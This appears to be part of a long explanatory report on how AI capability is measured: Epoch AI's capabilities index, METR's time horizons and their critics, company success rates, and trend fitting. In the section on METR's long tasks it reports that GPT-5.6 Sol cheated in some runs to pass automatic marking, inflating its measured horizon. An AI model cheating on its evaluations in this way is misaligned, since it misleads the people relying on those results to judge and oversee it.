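| LLaMA-7B | February 2023 | 96.0 | 85.6–103.4 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Anchor |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 137.3–140.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Anchor |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

These come from the September table. Two weeks later Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164.

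The anchors have no interval because Epoch AI fixes their values. Every other interval describes a model's position relative to the anchors, and the intervals usually widen with distance from them. GPT-5.1, which scores almost the same as GPT-5, has an interval of about two points. StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B, a weak model from 2023 with an ECI of 54, has an interval of 39 points. The index is much better at comparing recent models with one another than at showing how far AI has come since the weakest models on the list.

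Epoch AI changed its method on 4 November 2026, according to *Alexander Barry*, its page listing reports by the head of its capabilities team. Values from before and after the change don't belong in one series. The new version uses a Bayesian model that starts with very wide ranges for the capabilities and difficulties, then finds thousands of combinations of values that fit the observed scores well. An AI model's ECI is its average capability over these combinations, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5%.

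This makes it easier to compare two models whose intervals overlap, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If Fable 5 were ahead in 2,800 of 4,000 combinations, there would be a 70% chance that it was the more capable model by the index's measure. Overlap alone is a poor guide because the errors in the two models' scores tend to be correlated. For example, if the hardest tests are easier than Epoch AI estimates, both scores are probably too high.

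### Missing scores and new estimates

Most models have scores on only a few of the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The method estimates each model's capability from the benchmarks that model was tested on, allowing for their difficulty. It doesn't treat a missing score as zero or fill it with an average.

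An index built from incomplete results works well only if the missing results would have resembled the others. Epoch AI's own tests reduce the bias from companies that publish only favourable results, but they cover models unevenly. In a discussion of its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI said that it prioritised frontier models and had less complete results for small ones.

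A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to appear in the index. This keeps out models for which the evidence is too weak, but it could also delay adding a very strong one. If a new model scored 95% on every existing benchmark, it would have no ECI value until harder tests appeared.

The difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are the most likely to change when Epoch AI re-estimates the index. Ho and colleagues think the method overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks because nearly all scores on them are close to zero, where the curve is flat. The estimates should improve once some models start doing well.

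A model's settings can affect its score more than re-estimation does. In the older edition, which scored settings separately, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an ECI of 138.1 without extended reasoning and 142.5 with it. This 4.4-point difference is larger than many gaps between successive record holders.

### Which benchmarks go in

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the 59 benchmarks used to calculate index values for 264 models. The benchmarks include chess puzzles, programming tasks, factual questions and the first two versions of ARC-AGI. Epoch AI says it looks for tests that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. The formula requires scores between 0 and 1, so the index leaves out rankings such as WebDev Arena, which rate models by how often they beat one another.

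Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their selection probably favours mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks cover only a small part of useful work. Faults in the benchmarks also affect the index. It still includes SWE-bench Verified, although OpenAI audited that benchmark and found serious faults in many of its tasks. Removing it would make it harder to compare models that have few other tests in common.

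The number of entries matters as well as their quality. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without adding any questions. FrontierMath has four entries on the current list because Epoch AI includes both the old and the corrected versions of Tier 4 and of Tiers 1–3. A model tested on all four may have answered many of the same problems twice. Estimating difficulty for each question instead of each benchmark would avoid this, but results for individual questions are available for few benchmarks.

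The choice of tests can decide which model ranks first. Epoch AI calculates separate indices for mathematics (Math-ECI) and software engineering (SWE-ECI) on the same scale as its general index (ECI). A model with a Math-ECI of 170 does as well on mathematics tests as expected for a model with a general ECI of 170. In September 2026, Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering. A general index with more programming tests and fewer mathematics tests could have put Fable 5.1 first.

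### An index with chosen weights

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses a simpler method for its Intelligence Index, which is a weighted average of benchmark scores with weights set by the company. If an index had two equally weighted tests and a model scored 90% on one and 20% on the other, its index score would be 55. Anyone can check the calculation without estimating the tests' difficulty or assuming that scores follow a logistic curve.

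However, a weighted average cannot adjust for a change of tests. On 1 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 66, the highest it had measured, and GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 61. On 9 September, after revising the index, it gave them 53 and 47. Neither model had become worse. Fable 5.1's lead grew only from five points to six, so the comparison between them was almost unchanged.

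PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* later reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had taken first place with 65. Someone who compared this with the 66 from early September would conclude that Anthropic's newer model was slightly worse than its older one. A chart of this index over time should use scores from a single version.

A customer choosing between current models may prefer an index with fixed weights, especially if its tests resemble the work she needs done. A historian of AI needs something like the ECI, because models from 2023 and 2026 have few useful tests in common.

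### Whether one number is enough

The formula gives each model a single capability value, so it treats a model that is better at mathematics as better at everything else too. Actual results don't always fit this pattern. In the older edition of the index, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher ECI than GPT-5 mini at medium effort (146 versus 142) but solved less of FrontierMath (10% versus 19%).

Ho and colleagues tested the assumption by comparing the formula's predicted scores with the real ones. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than guessing the average every time. R² averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. These are good results for such a simple formula, but the estimates were based on the same scores, which makes the test easier than predicting new results.

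The errors also differed by company in a way that random errors would not. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found the same pattern using a different method, principal component analysis, on nearly the same data. This technique finds the combination of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the combination that accounts for the most of what remains. The first component was close to the ECI. The second, which he called "Claudiness", was high for models that were good at programming but poor at vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models. Together the two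 components accounted for most of the variation.

Claudiness, the second component, may not last. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that Claude models still did better at software engineering than expected from their general ECI. But the Math-ECI values of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general values, a smaller gap than for earlier models. If Anthropic chose to put more effort into mathematics, then the second component partly reflects a company's priorities, which can change with the next release.

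A large first component doesn't prove that models have one underlying general ability, because developers usually improve many things at once. A newer model may have better training data for programming, more practice at mathematics and a better way of handling images, and it will then beat an older model on nearly every test. Its scores would rise together even if the three improvements were unrelated.

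As in Desai and colleagues' study, specialisation looks small across the full range of models, here from an ECI of 54 to above 160, but large among the leaders. Astra was only two points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the general index, while its own scores in mathematics and software engineering were six points apart. A single number can therefore show that the models of 2026 are far ahead of those of 2023, but not which of the top three is best for a particular job.

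An index could give each model several capabilities instead, with each benchmark drawing on them in different proportions. With two, the formula becomes

expected score = σ(α₁C₁ + α₂C₂ − d)

where *d* again depends on how difficult the benchmark is. Such an index could show that a model had improved at recalling scientific facts but not at solving unfamiliar puzzles, which the ECI might report as a single modest gain. It would also be useful to give the same tests to groups of people and place them on each axis, since a model might be ahead of most adults on one and behind them on another.

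Adding more axes requires more scores per model, and scores are already scarce. The data also don't determine what the axes are. A researcher could use "mathematics" and "programming", or "general ability" and "a leaning towards programming", and get exactly the same predictions, much as turning a map doesn't change the distances between towns. Researchers therefore have to choose and name the axes, and a persuasive name can make an axis seem more real than it is.

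### Whether equal gains mean equal progress

On an interval scale, equal differences in number represent equal differences in the thing measured. Temperature in degrees Celsius is an example, since warming a litre of water from 20 to 30 degrees takes about as much heat as warming it from 40 to 50. Epoch AI similarly calls the ECI scale linear and says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

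An objection to such an index is that nobody has an independent measure of AI capability, as physicists have of heat, to check whether equal steps on the index represent equal gains in capability. IQ scores have the same weakness. Test makers scale them so that a population's results follow a bell curve, but this doesn't show that the step from 85 to 100 represents as much intelligence as the step from 115 to 130.

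Suppose the best model gains exactly 10 ECI points a year. The third and fourth columns below show the same models on two other scales. The value in the third column doubles with every 5 ECI points. The value in the fourth column starts at 50, and its distance from 100 halves with every 10 ECI points.

| Year | ECI | Doubling scale | Halving scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 140 | 4 | 75 |
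| 3 | 150 | 16 | 87.5 |
| 4 | 160 | 64 | 93.75 |

Progress is steady on the ECI, accelerating on the doubling scale and slowing on the halving scale. All three scales put the models in the same order. They also fit the benchmark results equally well, because converting a value back to the ECI gives the same expected scores. More test results therefore could not show which scale is right.

One reply is that the ECI's formula is the simplest, since it depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty. But it isn't the only simple one. If *A* = e^C and *B* = e^D, the formula becomes

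expected score = A^α / (A^α + B^α)

which depends only on the ratio of *A* to *B*. It is about as simple as the original and gives identical predictions, yet a straight line on the ECI becomes exponential growth in *A*. Simplicity can rule out some strange scales but not this one.

On any one benchmark, equal steps in the ECI multiply the odds of success on a question by the same factor, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. If the benchmark has a slope of 0.2, five ECI points multiply the odds by about 2.7, whether the model starts at 130 or at 160. A gain of ten points a year would multiply them by about 7.4 a year, compared with 2.7 for a gain of five. This can be checked against test results, but it gives no reason to assume that wages or scientific discoveries also rise in equal steps. Epoch AI warns that other things people care about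 may not be linear in the ECI.

Several useful claims don't need an interval scale. "Fable 5 is more capable than GPT-4" and "this model set a new record" remain true on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. Claims about delays also hold on any such scale, because they compare dates instead of differences in score. For example, in October 2026 Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, had reached the level of the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

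Whether AI is "improving twice as fast as before" depends on the scale. If the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises by 5 points one year and 10 the next, the rate of improvement has doubled on that index, but the two gains could be equal on a scale that compresses the upper range. Anyone who makes the claim should therefore state the unit, for example "twice as fast in ECI points", and explain why that unit matters.

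The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) agrees with a different kind of measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete. When Epoch AI launched the index, it noted that a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. This gives ECI points a more practical meaning, but it doesn't settle whether progress is steady or explosive, because the same models would follow a straight line in ECI points and an exponential curve in hours. The two measures could also share a bias, since people who design new tests tend to choose tasks that current models do poorly on, and developers then work on those tasks.

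## Measuring tasks by the time they take people

An ECI score of 160 means little to anyone who hasn't used models with similar scores. METR's time horizon is easier to picture because it is in hours, with the length of a task defined as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR released its chart of time horizons in March 2025, and forecasters and journalists have relied on it heavily since. But the figures are only as reliable as the timings behind them, which depend on whom METR timed and on what work.

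### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with tasks that a computer can mark, such as writing a function to a specification or training a program to sort data into classes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes a set of 228 tasks that take people up to 30 hours.

METR times software engineers on the tasks, giving them the same instructions and automatic marking that the models get. A task typically has about four human attempts. METR drops the failures and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If three engineers succeed after one, two and four hours, the length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timing, for instance because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

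Each model then tries the tasks several times without human help. Every run either passes or fails, and it makes no difference how long the model takes. METR fits a curve to each model's results, much like the one behind the ECI:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes people *t* minutes. A more capable model has a higher *a*, and *b* measures how steeply its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is 50%. The fit doesn't use release dates, so the exponential growth on METR's chart comes from the results rather than the method.

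A four-hour horizon means that a model passes about half of its runs on tasks like METR's that take people four hours. It doesn't mean that the model can work for four hours, or that it can do everything a person does in that time. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model trying the same task repeatedly passed every time or failed every time in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. So a 50% horizon mostly means that the model can do half the tasks of that length and can't do the other half.

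### Why the 80% horizon is much shorter

If a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope *b* of 0.5, the log-odds of success (the left-hand side of the formula) rise by 0.5 each time the task length halves.

| Time the task takes people | Log-odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | −1.0 | 27% |
| 8 hours | −0.5 | 38% |
| 4 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 hour | 1.0 | 73% |
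| 30 minutes | 1.5 | 82% |
| 15 minutes | 2.0 | 88% |

A success rate of 80% requires log-odds of ln(0.8/0.2), which is 1.39. The log-odds rise by 0.5 each time the task length halves, so reaching 1.39 takes 2.77 halvings, and four hours divided by 2^2.77 is 35 minutes. Someone could truthfully report this model's horizon as four hours, using 50% success, or as 35 minutes, using 80%. At 99% success the curve gives 25 seconds, although nobody should trust a fitted curve that far out.

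With a slope of 2, the 80% horizon would be almost two and a half hours, so the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons depends on how sharply a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. For real models it falls slowly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, as quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon grew by two minutes.

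Some of this contrast may come from fitting a separate slope to each model. METR has also tried one slope for all models, and Nguyen and Fithian confirm that a shared slope better predicts results on tasks left out of the fit. If GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 kept their current 50% horizons but shared a slope of 0.5, their 80% horizons would be about 20 and 42 minutes, and Opus 4.5 would have a clear lead at both levels.

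The success rate that matters depends on how easily someone can check the result. A programmer who can see within a minute whether a bug fix works loses little when half the attempts fail. If checking takes as long as doing the job, a model that fails half the time is hardly worth using.

### Selected values

METR corrected its calculations in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut would take Opus 4.5 from 4 hours 49 minutes to about 3 hours 50 minutes. The table marks the older values, which shouldn't appear on the same chart as the newer ones.

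| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon | March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | – | 20 min | Before |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | – | 25 min | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | Upper end above 20 h | 27 min | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 h | 5.3–66 h | – | After |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 h | – | About 4 h | After |

The values for Opus 4.6 come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the 80% value for Mythos Preview comes from Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*. If the values are accurate, the 80% horizon barely changed from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, then grew about ninefold by Mythos Preview. Because growth was so uneven, comparing any two neighbouring models is a poor way to judge progress.

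### Where the tasks run out

To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs some tasks that the model usually passes and some that it usually fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR had to add longer ones. Even in the enlarged set, only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. If a model solved three of those five, the Wilson formula would put its long-run success rate on such tasks between 23% and 88%. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable, which is why Mythos Preview has only a lower bound.

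The human times for the long tasks are also the least reliable. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, notes that they are more often guesses, and she doesn't take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally. In January 2026 she forecast that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed roughly 40. The interval for Opus 4.6, released only weeks later, included both numbers, so METR's measurement could not show whether models had already reached in February the level she forecast for December.

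Cheating is another problem. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 (nearly seven working weeks), depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. Because there are so few long tasks, a handful of runs that pass the automatic marking by cheating can flatten the top of the curve and push the 50% point far beyond the length of any task METR tested. Lee (2026) had already suggested in April, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that the chart might soon be obsolete.

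### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents evidence on the abilities that matter for AI research. It adds diagnostics for the time horizon and a separate index, the MCI, with its own statistical model.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the exponential trend continued and that the new tasks include some that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original set. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If this is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a slope of 0.5 would put the 80% horizon at about six hours.

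Longer tasks make it possible to measure more capable models, but more of the human times have to be estimated, because few people will sit a timed test that lasts for weeks. Nguyen and Fithian had warned a month earlier that the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI might not stay the same beyond the present range. Going from one-day tasks to one-week tasks could be much easier or much harder for a model than going from one-hour tasks to one-day tasks.

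METR also added more open-ended tasks that depend on judgement, and the models did badly on them. When it asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new kind of test and said the failures didn't surprise him. Developers improve models by having them practise on problems whose answers software can check, which works for code and mathematics but much less well for choosing a research direction.

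If a model can write a week's worth of code but can't design one useful evaluation, no single time horizon covers both tasks. A score of zero for evaluation design is hard to interpret on its own because it doesn't show whether the best designs were nearly good enough or hopeless. A graded score would be more useful for tracking progress between models.

### Whether longer tasks are harder for AI

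In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and Ernest Davis praised METR's tasks but rejected its scale. One task is to write a program that matches payments arriving in different currencies from different time zones, and experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes to do it. Marcus and Davis thought this was an excellent problem, but they objected to ranking its difficulty by how long it takes people.

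Marcus and Davis used counting the words in a passage as a counterexample. The time a person needs depends almost entirely on the passage's length, and counting a longer passage doesn't take more intelligence. METR gave GPT-4 a horizon of about four minutes, meaning that it was estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take people that long. Marcus and Davis argued that one could assemble a reasonable set of tasks averaging 30 seconds, and another averaging 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would get half of each right. They also complained that the measure mixes duration with an arbitrary 50% pass mark, and that people applied a result about software to thinking in general.

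Nguyen and Fithian used METR's data to test the link between how long tasks take people and how hard they are for AI. They estimated each task's difficulty from the passes and failures of 26 AI systems, then compared it with the human time. The two agreed well over the whole range, but difficulty barely increased between about 2 and 30 minutes. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore took much less improvement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart.

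This supports Marcus and Davis about GPT-4, whose horizon falls inside the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian's method substantially changes the horizons of six models in that region and moves some of them outside METR's published intervals. But the result doesn't support Marcus and Davis about the chart as a whole, because the original and revised curves nearly coincide for the strongest models. Within this set of software tasks, the time a task takes people is a good guide to how hard it is for AI, even if nobody has a theory of why.

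Outside software, the time a task takes people is often a poor guide to whether AI can do it. When METR tried the method on questions about videos, it found little correlation between human time and AI success. Nguyen and Fithian cite another team that found the same problem across a broad range of tasks from ordinary jobs. So Marcus and Davis were right that a four-hour horizon in programming does not reliably indicate how AI would perform on four hours of nursing or teaching. In January 2026, METR clarified the measure's limits in response to misinterpretations of its work.

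The objection to the 50% mark is the weakest part of the critics' case. METR also publishes 80% horizons, and any fixed pass mark between 0 and 100% gives a usable series. The greater risk is that people will leave out the percentage and turn "succeeds half the time on tasks that take five hours" into "can do five hours of work".

### Whom METR timed

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticises the human timings. METR's original chart used 170 tasks, 97 of them from a collection called HCAST, which supplied nearly all the tasks that take people between one minute and several hours. Those 97 tasks had 286 successful human attempts, or about three each. METR found the engineers who attempted them mainly through its staff's professional contacts, and many of the engineers did several tasks. Witkin argues that nobody can generalise from such a group to software engineers in general, let alone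 to "humans".

Witkin also thinks the pay rewarded slowness. The engineers received $50 to $100 an hour, a bonus for succeeding, and another for being the fastest. The speed bonus was the engineer's hourly rate times the task's average length, so an engineer on $75 an hour would get $150 for being the fastest on a two-hour task. If three equally quick engineers try the task, each can expect a third of this, or $50. If one of them takes an extra hour, she gains $75 in wages and gives up the $50. Witkin is right about the direction of the incentive, but a net gain of $25 is a small reward for an extra hour, especially if she could spend that hour on another paid task.

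Unfamiliarity with a task probably affects how long people take more than pay does. METR staff watched 50 recordings and saw that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, engineers spent 25% to 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. On problems from METR's own code, its staff were 5 to 18 times faster than hired engineers.

The right comparison group depends on the question. Like a newcomer, a model starts each task without knowing the code, so a newcomer's time is a fair measure of its skill. But an employer who wants to know whether the model can replace someone who has maintained the code for five years should use that person's time. By that standard, a five-hour horizon could shrink to one hour, or to 17 minutes.

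METR answers that the trend would hold even if every value were wrong by a factor of ten. If all the times are ten times too long, dividing them by ten lowers the whole line without changing its slope. Witkin replies that the error may grow with the length of the task. If insiders were 5 times faster on one-hour tasks and 18 times faster on twelve-hour ones, a rise in the horizon from 1 hour to 12 would become a rise from 12 minutes to 40, and a twelvefold gain would shrink to just over threefold.

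In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested part of this dispute. METR treats each human completion time as exact, and Witkin had predicted that realistic error margins for these times would be enormous. Including that uncertainty widened the intervals around the models' time horizons by only 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people had a larger effect, moving the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For Opus 4.6, the resulting range is about 5 to 28 hours, before any other source of error.

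METR drops failed human attempts, which leaves out many of the people who would have needed longest. It therefore underestimates how long the tasks take, and this makes the models look worse. Allowing for the failures raised the horizons by 28–47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger engineers, which would distort the times for long and short tasks differently and could change the trend.

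Contamination may also have raised some scores. Witkin traced 35 of the 46 groups of related HCAST tasks in the benchmark and found that METR listed 11 as having public solutions and another 10 as public without solutions. But contamination can't easily explain success on the long private tasks at the top of the chart.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from ordinary jobs. A program can score them, they involve no other people or AI agents, a single mistake seldom has serious consequences, and nothing in the environment changes on its own while the solver works. An engineer at a company, by contrast, may have to find out what the customer wants, wait for a colleague's answer and avoid breaking a system that thousands of people are using.

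METR rated its tasks longer than a minute on 16 kinds of "messiness". No model passed more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline. The result covers the models in METR's original study, so it is out of date as a measure of current ability. Messier tasks probably also take people longer, which would explain some of the difference in results. Still, two tasks of equal length can differ a good deal in difficulty if only one comes with a full specification.

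METR has tried a measure that suits open-ended work better. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper for budgets below that point and the person for budgets above it. METR tested the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps.

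METR estimated that people spend about 16 hours on each further 1% gain in speed, mostly on ideas that fail. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, this comes to roughly $2,500. Six models worked on the already fast program, with up to $10,000 each. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, which would buy 22 hours of human work at the assumed wage.

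This test improves on a pass mark by giving partial credit, counting the cost of computing, and comparing the models with people who know the project well. But it covers only one project, and METR stresses that the $2,500 figure for the human cost is very uncertain. If the true cost were twice as high, the agents would look considerably better.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies have begun to publish how often their own agents succeed at the work their researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports these estimates:

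| Human work the task would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved starting one, and 25% of those that required code for running finished models.

Ramez Naam used such data in November 2026 to argue that the famous charts badly exaggerate what AI can do. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The Google figure comes from a chart in the Gemini 4 Argon release, and the chart covers only one period. The 80% horizons he infers from ECI scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, which implies benchmark horizons of roughly nine and six hours.

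OpenAI's two published rates for October, 46% for tasks of 2–4 hours and 35% for tasks of 4–8 hours, allow a rough check. The midpoints of those ranges on a logarithmic scale are 2.8 and 5.7 hours. A curve through the two rates at those midpoints has a slope of 0.46. It reaches 50% at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes, the same as Naam's figure.

The exact match is partly luck. Naam adjusted his number upwards to allow for impossible or ambiguous requests and for faults in the agents' tools, and the check does not. It also extends a line from tasks of several hours down to tasks of 15 minutes. But the check shows that 16 minutes is a plausible reading of OpenAI's data, and that the same data support a horizon of more than two hours at the 50% mark.

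The choice of success rate also affects Naam's claim that the gap is widening. The same calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. By October, the 80% horizon, which Naam uses, had grown by only a quarter, while the 50% horizon had grown about 2.6-fold.

Naam's multiples of 33 and 41 also compare different kinds of hours. METR times outsiders on self-contained tasks, while OpenAI estimates the hours of human work in tasks from its own research, which its staff would presumably do faster than newcomers. If they were 5 to 18 times faster, as METR's staff were on their own code, this alone would reduce the 33-fold gap to between 2 and 7. Naam knows about this difference and points out that his gaps exceed the tenfold gap that METR's work had led people to expect. He is probably right that part of the gap would remain, and the obvious explanation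 is the messiness of real work.

His benchmark figure is also an estimate, which he gets by extending the rule of five ECI points per doubling to models beyond those used to establish it. METR did measure an 80% horizon of four hours for Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. That ratio understates the gap, since OpenAI's researchers had stronger models by October, but it shows how much of the factor of 33 depends on extrapolation.

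Company data also have weaknesses. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed what they ask agents to do as the models improved. If researchers assign harder tasks once agents can do the easy ones, the success rate can stay flat while ability rises. The rate can also rise just because researchers learn which requests to avoid. METR's fixed set of tasks doesn't have this problem, which is a good reason to keep both kinds of evidence.

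Even a task done well may add little to the finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180%, while software releases rose by 30%. With a 180% increase, each release involves more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra activity may go into better software. But people still have to decide what to build, review the code and take responsibility for shipping it, and a model's time horizon can double without any of that work getting faster.

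## Fitting a trend and testing for acceleration

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon each give a series of dated values. The simplest way to get a rate of progress from such a series is to draw a straight line through it:

y = a + bt

Here *t* is the release date in years and *b* is the gain per year. The usual method, least squares, chooses the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points.

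For the index, *y* is the score. Time horizons grow by multiplication, so analysts first take their logarithm. In base 2, a gain of 1 is one doubling, and the doubling time is 1/*b* years. If *b* is 4, the time horizon doubles every three months. A straight line on this logarithmic scale means exponential growth, so acceleration means that the doubling time is getting shorter.

### Choices that change the slope

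A trend line fitted only to record-setting models describes the best AI available, which matters more for AGI than the typical release described by a line through every model. The full set includes small, cheap models that nobody expected to lead. But luck affects which models set records, because a model is more likely to set one if it scores too high by chance. More frequent releases also add points to the recent end of the line.

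To check whether data preparation affects the results, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) analyzes the same data prepared in four ways: record-setters only, the main numbered releases from three companies, the best score available on each day, and a daily series that rises smoothly from one record to the next. Its main conclusions hold for all four.

The start date can matter more. These rates come from Epoch AI's list of record holders, and each is measured from an earlier record holder to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026.

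| Starting model | Gain up to Claude Fable 5 | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 36.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 32.5 points | 16.5 points |
| o1, December 2024 | 19.8 points | 13.4 points |

Someone who wanted to show rapid progress could start the trend line in June 2024, just before two unusually large jumps. Starting it six months later, just after them, lowers the rate by almost a fifth.

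Measurement error changes the slope of the fitted line most when it affects the earliest or latest models. Suppose five models come out six months apart, each with twice the time horizon of the one before. If an error doubles the measured horizon of the newest model, the fitted doubling time falls from six months to five. The same error in the middle model would raise the whole line without changing its slope, so the doubling time would stay at six months.

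Estimates for the newest models also tend to have the largest errors. When Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, the newsletter Understanding AI warned that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months might be a statistical artefact. An analyst can reduce this problem by giving uncertain points less weight, usually in inverse proportion to the square of their standard error. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, so a model whose interval spans one doubling would get about 13 times as much weight. Epoch AI gave all points equal weight.

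### From 12 hours to a month of work

METR's data have given doubling times of 207 days for 2019–2025, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These figures are consistent because the 2019–2025 estimate averages slower early growth with faster recent growth.

A forecaster who thinks progress has changed pace should prefer a recent window, but it will contain fewer models. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR's original study had already suggested a doubling time of three to five months from 2024 on, based on only six data points. Models released since then have supported that estimate.

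Suppose the forecaster wants to know when models will reach a 50% time horizon of 167 hours, about a month of work. Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, so reaching 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the table also gives dates for both ends.

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 207 days |
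|---|---|---|---|
| 66 hours | June 2026 | July 2026 | November 2026 |
| 12 hours | January 2027 | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| 5.3 hours | April 2027 | November 2027 | December 2028 |

The choice of window moves the date by about 15 months if the starting value is held at 12 hours, and uncertainty about a single model moves it by about 16 months if the doubling time is held at 131 days. A forecast that gives only the middle row therefore omits about half of the uncertainty in the date.

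Later measurements can narrow the range. If GPT-6 Astra's reported success on week-long tasks means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 66-hour figure for Opus 4.6 was almost certainly too high. The models were released seven months apart, so a rise from 12 to 40 hours would imply a doubling time of 121 days. If Opus 4.6's horizon was actually 5.3 hours, the doubling time would be 72 days.

### How to detect a break

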